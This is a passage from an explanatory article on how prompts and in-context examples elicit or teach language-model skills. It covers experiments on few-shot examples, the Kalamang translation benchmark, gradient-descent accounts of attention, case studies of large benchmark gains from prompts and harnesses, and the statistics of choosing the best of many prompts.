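|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
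| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Detective stories | GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Detective stories | Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |

Eight times as many examples did not improve GPT-5.2's performance in geometry, perhaps because it already had the information they could supply. Models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer often got worse with more examples, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 sometimes did. But on simple classification tasks, models of this kind improved steadily with more examples.

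Chung and colleagues then varied the examples to find out why they help. If a model answers by copying from similar cases, much as Hsu and Lai's random network averages stored answers, then examples that resemble the new question should help most. They did when the task was to sort bank customers' queries by topic. In mathematics and the detective stories, the most similar examples did worse than the least similar ones or an unselected set, so copying is a poor explanation there.

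Another test suggests that examples elicit a skill the model already has. Worked solutions that a model had written itself helped it more than correct solutions from the data set or solutions from a stronger model. This was true even for some sets in which all the model's own answers were wrong, and such solutions can hardly teach it a method it lacks.

In a third test, Chung and colleagues kept all the questions and answers but put the same irrelevant reasoning after every question. With 128 geometry examples, this lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%. They conclude that the models learn procedures from the examples. But Qwen3-8B scored only 57.6% with 16 examples, so it kept nearly nine tenths of its gain from the additional examples even when the reasoning was irrelevant. Reordering the examples also had a larger effect than either drop, raising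 Qwen3-14B's score by up to five points at 64 examples.

*AdapShot* mentions a further distinction, which Zou and colleagues drew in 2025. Models coped with 64,000 tokens of examples when a task required only a few relevant ones. When a task required combining information from all the examples, some models got worse at 16,000 tokens. A model may therefore fail to learn a task even when a long prompt contains enough information to teach it.

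### Recognising a task and learning it

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each marked positive or negative. A model might work out from the examples how the labels relate to the reviews, or it might only recognize that the task is to judge sentiment and then do so as it learned to in training. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call the first process "task learning" and the second "task recognition". Task recognition is a form of elicitation, while task learning is closer to teaching. Experimenters can separate the two by changing the labels.

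In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones. They tested six models of up to 175 billion parameters on 26 data sets, usually with 16 examples. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. When there are two possible labels, random ones are right half the time, but even labels that were all wrong preserved at least 92% of the improvement from correct examples in three of four comparisons.

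Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when answers were read off in the standard way. The examples evidently helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to format them.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels on the example reviews, so that positive reviews were labeled negative and vice versa. They still scored answers by the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% after correct examples and 22.5% after swapped ones. Small models hardly changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models dropped only to about the level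 of guessing.

Pan and colleagues compared random labels with arbitrary ones, such as numbers, whose meaning changed from one test question to the next. With random labels, even the smallest models did better than guessing, but larger models and more examples did not improve performance. Both improved performance with arbitrary labels. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and Meta's OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary labels as with the normal ones.

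These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of Min and colleagues' tests used 16 examples and models of at most 13 billion parameters, and Pan and colleagues also found little difference between correct and random labels for small models with few examples. The difference grew with model size because only the scores with correct labels rose. Some of the effects that Min and colleagues averaged were also large, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on financial news.

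The largest GPT-3 model learned arbitrary labels but did not follow swapped ones. These results are compatible because a swapped label conflicts with the word's ordinary meaning. More examples do not necessarily remove that conflict. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels, even when the prompt held as many examples as the experiment allowed. Extra training on following instructions made Google's PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels but less likely to follow swapped ones.

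The models learned very little from the prompts in these experiments. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones needs only one bit of information to learn that the labels are swapped. With arbitrary labels, it must also work out which distinction the labels mark, but it may have learned to make that distinction in training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that what they call task learning could partly be an advanced form of task recognition.

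Wei and colleagues also report a case that is harder to explain as recognition of a familiar concept. Large enough models could classify lists of numbers into two arbitrarily named groups separated by a linear rule, which compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold. A particular set of weights is not a familiar concept like sentiment, so the model had to infer the rule from information in the examples, using an ability it already had.

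### A language from a book

The clearest case of teaching a model through its prompt involves Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no online text. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced the benchmark Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates new sentences between English and Kalamang using reference material. *Cartridges* (2025) describes this material as a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of sentences. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) reports that models were compared with a person who did not speak Kalamang and worked from the same material.

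The usual score, ChrF, measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports a score of 45.8 for translation into Kalamang in the first study, where the models' context windows could not hold the whole book. Gemini 1.5 Pro later received the whole book and scored 59.1, higher than the human. The prompt must have supplied the vocabulary, so it did more than draw out a latent skill, but the model could not have copied its answers from the prompt because the sentences to translate were new.

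But a grammar book contains both explanations and many translated examples. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the two and tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with each part. They combined the benchmark's two sets of 50 test sentences and used ChrF++, a version of the score that also accounts for word order.

| Material in the prompt | Length in thousands of tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
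|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99.6 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the book's translated words and sentences | 18.3 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only the book's explanations | 81.3 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's sentences with word-by-word glosses | 22.7 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A few sentences chosen for each word to translate | 0.8 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The translated examples take up less than a fifth of the book but account for most or all of the improvement. The examples alone did slightly better than the whole book when translating into English. The whole book did better when translating into Kalamang, scoring 3.6 points more than the plain examples but only 0.7 more than the examples with glosses. A prompt of about 800 tokens did better than the whole book at translating into Kalamang, because it contained sentences that shared words with the one to translate.

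Even the explanations alone raised the scores considerably, but Aycock and colleagues attribute the differences between prompts to vocabulary rather than to grammar the model learned. Translations were better when more of the test sentences' words appeared in the prompt, and the book's explanations brought no significant benefit beyond that. This is a correlation across a small number of prompts, so it doesn't rule out a small contribution from grammar. When both prompts included a word list and the extra sentence pairs, the whole book still scored three points higher than the examples alone for translation into Kalamang, though slightly lower for translation into English.

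Gemini 1.5 Flash could use grammar in other tasks. It was best at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when the prompt contained the translated examples and a description, about 68,000 tokens long, of general features of Kalamang and English, such as word order. The model dates from 2024, and newer models may learn more from explanations.

The prompt thus mainly taught Gemini words and sentence patterns, and the model already had a general ability to translate. The prompt included different sentences for each question, but they were chosen using only the words in the question, so the selection didn't encode the answer. The scores need some caution because, as Aycock and colleagues point out, the test sentences are short and easy, and the human translator may have learned from the test questions while working through them.

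### Reading examples as a weight update

One proposal for how a model could learn from examples without any change to its weights is that attention to the examples does the same calculation as a step of training. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a simplified case.

Suppose the prompt contains N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and we want to fit a rule of the form y = wx. The average squared error, halved for convenience, is

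L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent, the basic method of training, reduces the error by moving w a little way down the slope of L. With a step size η, the change is

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If w starts at zero, this becomes (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ. After one step, the prediction for a new number x is therefore

Δw · x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x)

Linear attention adds up the values vᵢ, each multiplied by the product of its key kᵢ and the query q, without the exponentials and averaging of ordinary attention. Its output is Σ vᵢ (kᵢ q). If the layer's weights set each value to yᵢ, each key to xᵢ and the query to x, and multiply the result by η/N, the output is exactly the prediction after one step of training.

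For example, if the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.4, one step of gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, which predicts 6 for x = 3. Linear attention also gets 6, without computing w, by multiplying the stored answers 2 and 4 by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and adding the results. The same derivation works when x and y are vectors and w is a matrix.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained such a layer on thousands of small problems, each with a new linear rule. The trained weights matched the construction, apart from a rescaling that makes no difference. Here the weights hold a method for fitting rules, and the prompt supplies the data for a rule the model has never seen. The researchers expected the result to explain only a limited part of what happens in larger models.

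Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a more general account, which doesn't require linear attention. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer goes to a small network that first multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for a question on its own, and b the output when the prompt also contains examples. A change ΔW has the same effect as the examples if (W + ΔW)a = Wb. The smallest such change is

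ΔW = W(b − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

With single numbers, if W = 3, a = 2 and b = 4, then ΔW = 3. The changed weight is 3 + 3 = 6, and 6 × 2 = 12, the same as 3 × 4. For a whole transformer, the formula applies in every layer, along with a change to some added constants. Dherin and colleagues found that the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million in a ten-layer network. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to newer designs.

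The equation is exact, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything. It holds for random weights and for any prompt, including an instruction to repeat the number 217,916. Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time produces a series of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as steps of gradient descent. They concede that this is a matter of algebra, because one can write any series of changes that way by choosing a suitable loss.

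Moreover, ΔW depends on a, and therefore on the question. The theorem shows that each question has a weight change that replaces the examples, whereas ordinary training produces one change for all questions. Dherin and colleagues tried to close this gap by fitting a single change to as many as 100 questions. That change also worked well on new questions, but only in a one-layer model for linear regression. In similar small models, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

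Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that we can learn little about language models from a transformer that can imitate gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained theirs only on regression problems, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. In a model of LLaMA's size, the weights constructed to imitate gradient descent would include some matrices with more than 99.99% of their entries equal to zero, and LLaMA's real matrices are far less sparse.

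Shen and colleagues also point out that gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but rearranging eight examples in a prompt changed LLaMA-7B's predictions. This argument is weaker against versions of gradient descent that process one example at a time, since their results also depend on order. In further tests, prompting and fine-tuning changed LLaMA-7B's predictions in different ways. Gradient descent therefore remains an open hypothesis for how language models use the examples in a prompt, though it is a proven mechanism for some small transformers.

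### Where prompting ends and training begins

Aycock and colleagues put the book's roughly 1,200 sentence pairs in a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Flash and fine-tuned NLLB, a small translation model, on the same pairs. NLLB scored higher into Kalamang (34.2 to Gemini's 26.6), and Gemini scored higher into English (33.1 to NLLB's 28.6). Fine-tuning Gemini on the pairs gave scores 6 to 12 points lower than putting them in its prompt, perhaps because the model had already had so much instruction training.

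With Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning and prompting worked best together. When translating into Kalamang, the model fine-tuned on the sentences scored 18.5 without help in the prompt and 28.8 when the prompt also contained the sentences with glosses. A version that had not been trained on the sentences scored 20.3 with the same prompt. Most of the information was the same in all three cases, so how much a model benefits from it depends on whether it comes through training, the prompt, or both.

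*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares the two methods on invented facts that could not have appeared in pretraining. With the same data, in-context learning often generalised more flexibly. Fine-tuned models tend to have trouble with reversals, such as naming A's child after learning that A is B's mother, but they could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure. Fine-tuning also worked better when the data included conclusions that the model had drawn in context. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that many other comparisons are hard to interpret because they use different models for the two methods.

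Training is usually defined as a change to a model's weights, so a prompt with a thousand examples is still a prompt. This definition is easy to apply and reflects a practical difference, because a prompt's effect ends when someone removes it. It also means that giving a frozen Gemini a Kalamang book in its prompt falls into the same category as asking it to work in steps.

The other view is that the information supplied is what matters. Sentence pairs in Kalamang provide the same missing vocabulary whether they come from a prompt or from fine-tuning. Branwen's remark that longer prompts increasingly resemble training fits this view. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also put prompts and fine-tuning data on one scale by comparing program lengths. Min and colleagues describe a similar disagreement over the word "learn". In the strict sense, a model learns only if it picks up the connection between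 questions and answers from the examples, and they found little sign of that. In a broader sense, adapting to the format and the range of answers is learning too. *Nested Learning* (2025) also uses a broad definition, covering any ability to adapt to and learn from a context.

The information in a prompt is a better guide to whether a skill was latent than the presence or absence of a change in the model's weights. If teaching required a change in weights, a frozen model could never count as having been taught, even with a dictionary in its prompt. But a prompt can supply much more information than the model uses. The labels made little difference to the models Min and colleagues tested, and Gemini gained little from 81,000 tokens of grammatical explanation. Experiments that change a prompt's content and measure the effect on the answers are therefore better evidence of whether it taught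 the model than the prompt's length.

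## Case reports of large benchmark gains from prompting

A 40-point gain from a new prompt means little unless we know what the prompt contained, how its writers found it, what they compared it with, and whether they had already seen the test problems. Some well-known gains came from a single sentence with no information about the problems, while others came from prompts or software that supplied much of the strategy.

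### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after each question. They then gave the model's reasoning back to it and asked for the final answer. In the baseline, they asked for the answer straight away.

The table shows the percentage of questions that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered correctly under greedy decoding. The researchers used two ways of asking for the final answer: a phrase adapted to the type of question, such as "the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the fixed phrase "The answer is".

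| Test | Adapted request | Adapted request, with steps | "The answer is" | "The answer is", with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| Following a coin through four flips | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |

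Both requests produce large gains on word problems. On GSM8K, the model gets about 400 more answers right, and the same sentence was used on 12 data sets. The sentence was chosen from 16 candidates, a choice that supplies only four bits of information. The arithmetic must therefore have come from the weights, which makes this a clear case of elicitation. The baseline had given the model no room to work through the calculations.

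On StrategyQA, the score rose by 42 points with the adapted request, but the baseline was only 12.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was probably not answering yes or no at all. With the other request, the baseline was 54.3% and the gain disappeared. More than half of the gain on coin flips also disappeared with that request.

Written working seems to matter more than the examples themselves. Eight examples that gave only the answers raised the MultiArith score to 33.8%, less than half the score with the single sentence. Eight examples that included working raised it to 93.0%.

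Such phrases do much less for recent models. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 difficult science questions, 25 times each. "Think step by step" improved the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%. But these gains are relative to a prompt that told the models to answer without any thinking, and many of them write out some working by default. For models trained to reason before they answer, the effect ranged from a 3.3% loss to a 3.1% gain, and replies took 20 to 80% longer.

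The benefit of having a model work in steps also depends on the type of task. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, an analysis of more than 100 papers, found strong benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On a broad test of knowledge, working in steps made almost no difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

Some newer models still improve greatly with prompting. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), asking for reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% on one level of a spatial test, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 15.6 points on the same level. On another level, most of the open-weight models lost 14 to 27 points, largely because their replies no longer followed the required data format. Drops caused by formatting don't show whether spatial reasoning changed. Mistral-7B's share of valid replies fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

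### Medprompt

Medprompt is a method for multiple-choice questions that Microsoft researchers developed on medical exams. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, describe three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes an explanation and an answer for each question in a training set, and the software discards those with a wrong answer.
2. For a new question, the software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's explanations.
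3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer wins.

On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the score was 81.4% with five examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. When the researchers tested the techniques by introducing them one at a time, explanations added 3.4 points, and examples and voting added 2.2 points each. They warn that a different order would have given different figures, because the techniques affect one another.

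The baseline already had examples, so explanations and voting account for only 5.6 of the 8.8 points. Choosing similar examples probably explains some of the rest. A change of model may also contribute, because Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, attribute the 81.4% to the first release of GPT-4 and say Medprompt ran on the newer GPT-4 Turbo. The same report has a cleaner comparison on the Japanese medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after the method was finished. GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.3% with five examples and 92.7% with Medprompt, a gain of 5.4 points.

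In the original study, the researchers also set aside a random fifth of each of nine medical data sets until they had settled on the method. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on these held-out questions and 90.6% on the rest. On eight further tests, including ones in law, accounting and philosophy, it beat a prompt without examples by 7.3 points on average, about the same gain as in medicine. Fitting to the test questions can't explain these gains.

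It is harder to say how much Medprompt draws out what GPT-4 already knows and how much it teaches the model something new. The five solved questions on related topics in the prompt could supply a missing medical fact. But GPT-4 did better with fixed examples containing its own explanations (86.9%) than with examples containing explanations that clinical experts had written for a rival system (83.8%). If the main benefit were new medical knowledge, one would expect the experts' explanations to do at least as well.

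Voting adds no information to the prompt. Suppose the model picks the right option in 70% of its attempts at a question and the same wrong option in the rest. The majority of five independent attempts is right 84% of the time. If the model picks the right option in only 40% of attempts, the majority is right 32% of the time. In this example, voting helps only if the model already picks the right option in more than half of its attempts.

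Newer models soon made most of these prompting techniques unnecessary. OpenAI's o1-preview, trained to reason before it answers, scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt. Adding five examples to the prompt significantly lowered its score, while voting still helped on every test. Nori and colleagues conclude that training had begun to provide what prompt engineers used to supply. Because o1-preview has different weights, its score doesn't show that the older model had a latent ability to reach 96%.

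### Hints for Olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems that require full proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had one model write a proof, revise it, and then check it under a second prompt that asked for a list of every error and gap. The model used this list to correct the proof, and the cycle repeated. The pipeline accepted a proof only after it passed five checks.

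With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025. (The paper gives this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.) The paper's baseline is an independent evaluation in which each model chose the best of its own 32 attempts. The models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively.

The first two versions of the paper used only Gemini, and their prompts suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. These hints are open to objection because choosing a method is part of solving an Olympiad problem, and contestants get no such advice. Someone who recommends induction for a problem may also know that it works there, and if so, the prompt contains part of the solution.

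Huang and Yang reply that such general hints give no insight into a specific problem and only reduce searching. They then deleted the hints and changed nothing else. Gemini still produced correct proofs of both problems, but used more computation. In the fourth version, all three models solved the five problems without hints.

The rerun shows that the hints weren't necessary. The solutions with hints could not have shown this alone, because they would have looked the same even if Gemini never tried induction without a hint. The rerun also illustrates how information in a prompt can replace computation. If Gemini would have tried induction in a quarter of its runs anyway, the hint supplied two bits and saved about three runs in four.

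The rest of the gain came from general instructions and additional computing. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request and nearly always used them all on its first attempt, so each further step let it reason for longer. The researchers also ran the whole procedure repeatedly. The comparison with the best of 32 attempts therefore can't separate the effect of the prompts' wording from that of the extra computation. All three models failed on Problem 6, where Gemini based its proof on a false claim about how tiles can lie on a grid.

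The 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students was a better test because it took place after the pipeline's code was public. Outside evaluators ran that code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pipeline scored 94.5% and Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed them third and 92nd among the 434 human participants. Nobody could have adapted the pipeline's instructions to these problems, so the result supports the claim that the pipeline brings out latent skill.

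### A published prompt for an open problem

With an open research problem, the person writing the prompt doesn't know the answer, so the prompt can't contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. OpenAI released the proof and the prompt.

The conjecture is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines called edges. If removing any one edge never disconnects part of the network, then under the conjecture one can choose closed loops so that every edge lies on exactly two of them. In a tetrahedron, for example, the outlines of the four triangular faces are such loops, because each of the six edges borders two faces.

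OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* is two pages long. It defines the terms and tells the model to assume that a proof exists. It lets the model run up to 64 agents at once, with instructions that they start from very different approaches and check one another's proofs for specific mistakes, such as treating a closed path that repeats an edge as a single loop. The prompt also rules out partial results and requires at least eight hours of work, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the run took just under an hour.

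The proof can be compared with these instructions. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* explains that earlier results reduce the problem to graphs with three edges at every point. They also let each edge be labeled with a string of three bits, not all zero, so that the three labels at every point add up to 000 (bits add without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0). The new step replaces each label with a pair of strings that differ by that label, chosen so that any string found at a point appears on exactly two of the edges there.

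If the labels at a point are 100, 010 and 110, the pairs {000, 100}, {100, 110} and {000, 110} meet the condition, since each of the three strings appears twice. The edges whose pair contains 000 form closed loops, because every point has either two such edges or none. The same is true of the other seven strings, and since each edge has two strings, it lies on exactly two loops.

The points at either end of an edge may require different pairs, and making them agree amounts to solving a system of linear equations. A solution always exists, because any obstacle would have to be an odd number, while the relevant sum is even because it counts each edge twice.

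The prompt doesn't mention the pairs, the equations or the theorem that supplies the labels. Its closest hint is "flow formulations", one of 11 kinds of approach in a list, and the labels are a type of flow. The instruction to assume a proof exists gave the agents at most one bit of information in practice, and it would have misled them if the conjecture had been false.

The prompt still contains expertise. Boldt (2026) says in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* that the prompt's writers undoubtedly knew the conjecture's pitfalls. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland describes most of the prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in enough effort. These views are compatible, since a list of pitfalls helps the agents reject false proofs but doesn't show them how to find a correct one. There is no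 baseline of runs with only the statement of the conjecture, which would show how much the instructions contributed.

In other mathematical results from 2026, people supplied anything from most of the strategy to almost nothing:

- In *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026), a human team reduced the conjecture to an optimisation problem with 14 variables, which provided the overall strategy. Google's Gemini then worked with their guidance in some phases and alone in others.
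- *Solutions to Three Spline-Related Conjectures* (2026) reports that ChatGPT found and proved one lemma after its user had hinted at "a connection with spherical harmonics". It produced a counterexample to another conjecture on the spot.
- Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training who got ChatGPT to solve a problem left by Paul Erdős. The method was new to experts, so it is unlikely to have come from him.
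- Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) tells how a staff member challenged Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. That attempt didn't prove it, but it improved a longstanding bound on a related problem.

Outsiders can't always check such accounts. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician says that no human intervened once the model had the problem. But Boldt notes that OpenAI published neither the exact prompt nor any surrounding software. He wants publishing both to be standard, partly so that others can repeat a run several times and compare results.

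Individual successes also don't show how often the same prompt fails. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) applies a fixed prompt to randomly sampled conjectures. The prompt gives no hints, tells the model not to assume that a conjecture is true, and allows "unresolved" as an answer. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, used new problems whose solutions nobody had published. According to Boldt, four systems worked on its second set of ten problems without human help, and seven of the problems received at least one acceptable solution.

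### Puzzle games and the software around the model

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the model sees a coloured grid and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The official prompt contains little more than a statement that this is a game and an instruction to win. A model's score for a level is the number of moves a good human player needed divided by the number the model used, squared, with a cap for very short solutions. If the person took 10 moves and the model took 100, the model scores 1%. The best models scored below 1% overall in March 2026.

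People soon built harnesses for these games, which are software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools. ARC Prize hired researchers to develop harnesses for three public games, then tested them on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without it.

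ARC Prize concludes that models can read the grids and control the games with the right handcrafted strategy, but that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. The example supports the second point less well than the first. TR87 is not among the three games the researchers worked on, so the harness seems to have carried over to one new game and failed on another. In the extreme case, a harness that ARC Prize itself released scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, so the harness supplies all the answers.

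Other harness changes give the model no strategy. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise long histories instead. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted the change. The Decoder quotes him as allowing general-purpose settings that are available to all users and "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3".

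The same kind of change had an even larger effect on OpenAI's next flagship model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on non-public games. At high reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness, where it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its private reasoning. At the lowest effort setting, its score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%.

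Even when the prompt is plain, a model may already have learned about the benchmark in training. In an earlier test with ARC's static puzzles, where numbers stand for colours, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data.

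### Did the old score understate the model?

OpenAI attributes the low score more to the harness than to the model. A more cautious interpretation is that the new score measures the model and its set-up together. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* similarly treats each gain or loss from its reasoning prompts as a property of a model paired with a prompt template.

The new score does reflect both the model and its setup, but so does the old one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with software that erased its reasoning after every move. The setup's influence is therefore no reason to prefer the lower score. A more useful question is whether whatever was added to the model did any of the work that the test is supposed to measure.

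Keeping a model's reasoning between moves did none of that work. The stored reasoning was the model's own, and human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The old score therefore understated the model's ability, as did the score from Kojima and colleagues' baseline, which demanded an answer with no room for working. The case is less clear with tools, as when Astra wrote and ran its own maze solvers and planning programs in a more elaborate harness. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools combined, because the human players could not run code. The results are still good evidence of skill at programming, as GPT-4o's were in the Game of 24.

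When the added part is a strategy, whether success shows latent skill depends on which skill is being tested. Opus 4.6's 97.1% on TR87 shows that it could carry out a suitable strategy, even though it had scored 0.0% without one. But ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out for itself how to play an unfamiliar game, and the 0.0% is the fairer measure of that skill. Similarly, the lemma is evidence that ChatGPT could develop the connection to spherical harmonics and prove a result from it, but the user's hint gave it the idea of looking there.

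## The statistics of trying many prompts and reporting the best

Kojima and colleagues chose "Let's think step by step" from 16 candidates, and a prompt optimiser may try hundreds. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that research papers rarely describe how their prompts came about. The omission matters because the best of many scores tends to be too high, even if every prompt is equally good, an effect known as the winner's curse.

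### Fifty equally good prompts

Suppose a model answers 60% of all questions of some kind correctly, whichever of 50 prompts it receives. We score each prompt on its own random set of 100 questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The scores follow roughly a bell curve around 60%, and the highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the middle. The expected best score is therefore

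60 + 2.25 × 4.9 ≈ 71%

Comparing this prompt with an average one will show a gain of 11 points, although no prompt is better than any other. With 1,000 questions per prompt, the standard error falls to 1.55 points and the expected best score falls to 63.5%. The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of prompts.

| Equally good prompts tried | 100 questions each | 1,000 questions each |
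|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.5% | 62.4% |
| 50 | 71.0% | 63.5% |
| 1,000 | 75.9% | 65.0% |

An ordinary confidence interval gives little protection when only the best of 50 prompts is reported. A 95% interval lies entirely above the true accuracy about 2.5% of the time. The best prompt's interval contains the true accuracy only if this happens to none of the 50, and the chance of that is 0.975⁵⁰, or about 28%.

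In practice, people usually score all the prompts on the same questions. If the sample happens to contain many easy questions, all 50 scores rise together, which doesn't help any one prompt to win. The errors are then correlated, and only the part that differs between prompts inflates the best score. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the expected inflation becomes

2.25 × 4.9 × √(1 − ρ)

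The inflation is 7.8 points for ρ = 0.5 and 3.5 points for ρ = 0.9. If all the prompts lead to the same answers, there is no inflation. Testing prompts on the same questions can also increase the inflation, though this is unusual. For example, on yes-or-no questions, a prompt that always produces "yes" does well exactly when one that always produces "no" does badly, so one of the two always scores at least 50%.

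In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated equally good candidates on 500 shared questions of varying difficulty. On average, the best of three scores was 1.5 points too high, and the best of 50 was 4.0 points too high. With independent errors, the best of 50 would have been about 4.9 points too high. When they compared two equally good systems, the one with 50 candidates outscored the one with three in 94% of the simulations.

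### How much the choice can reveal about the answers

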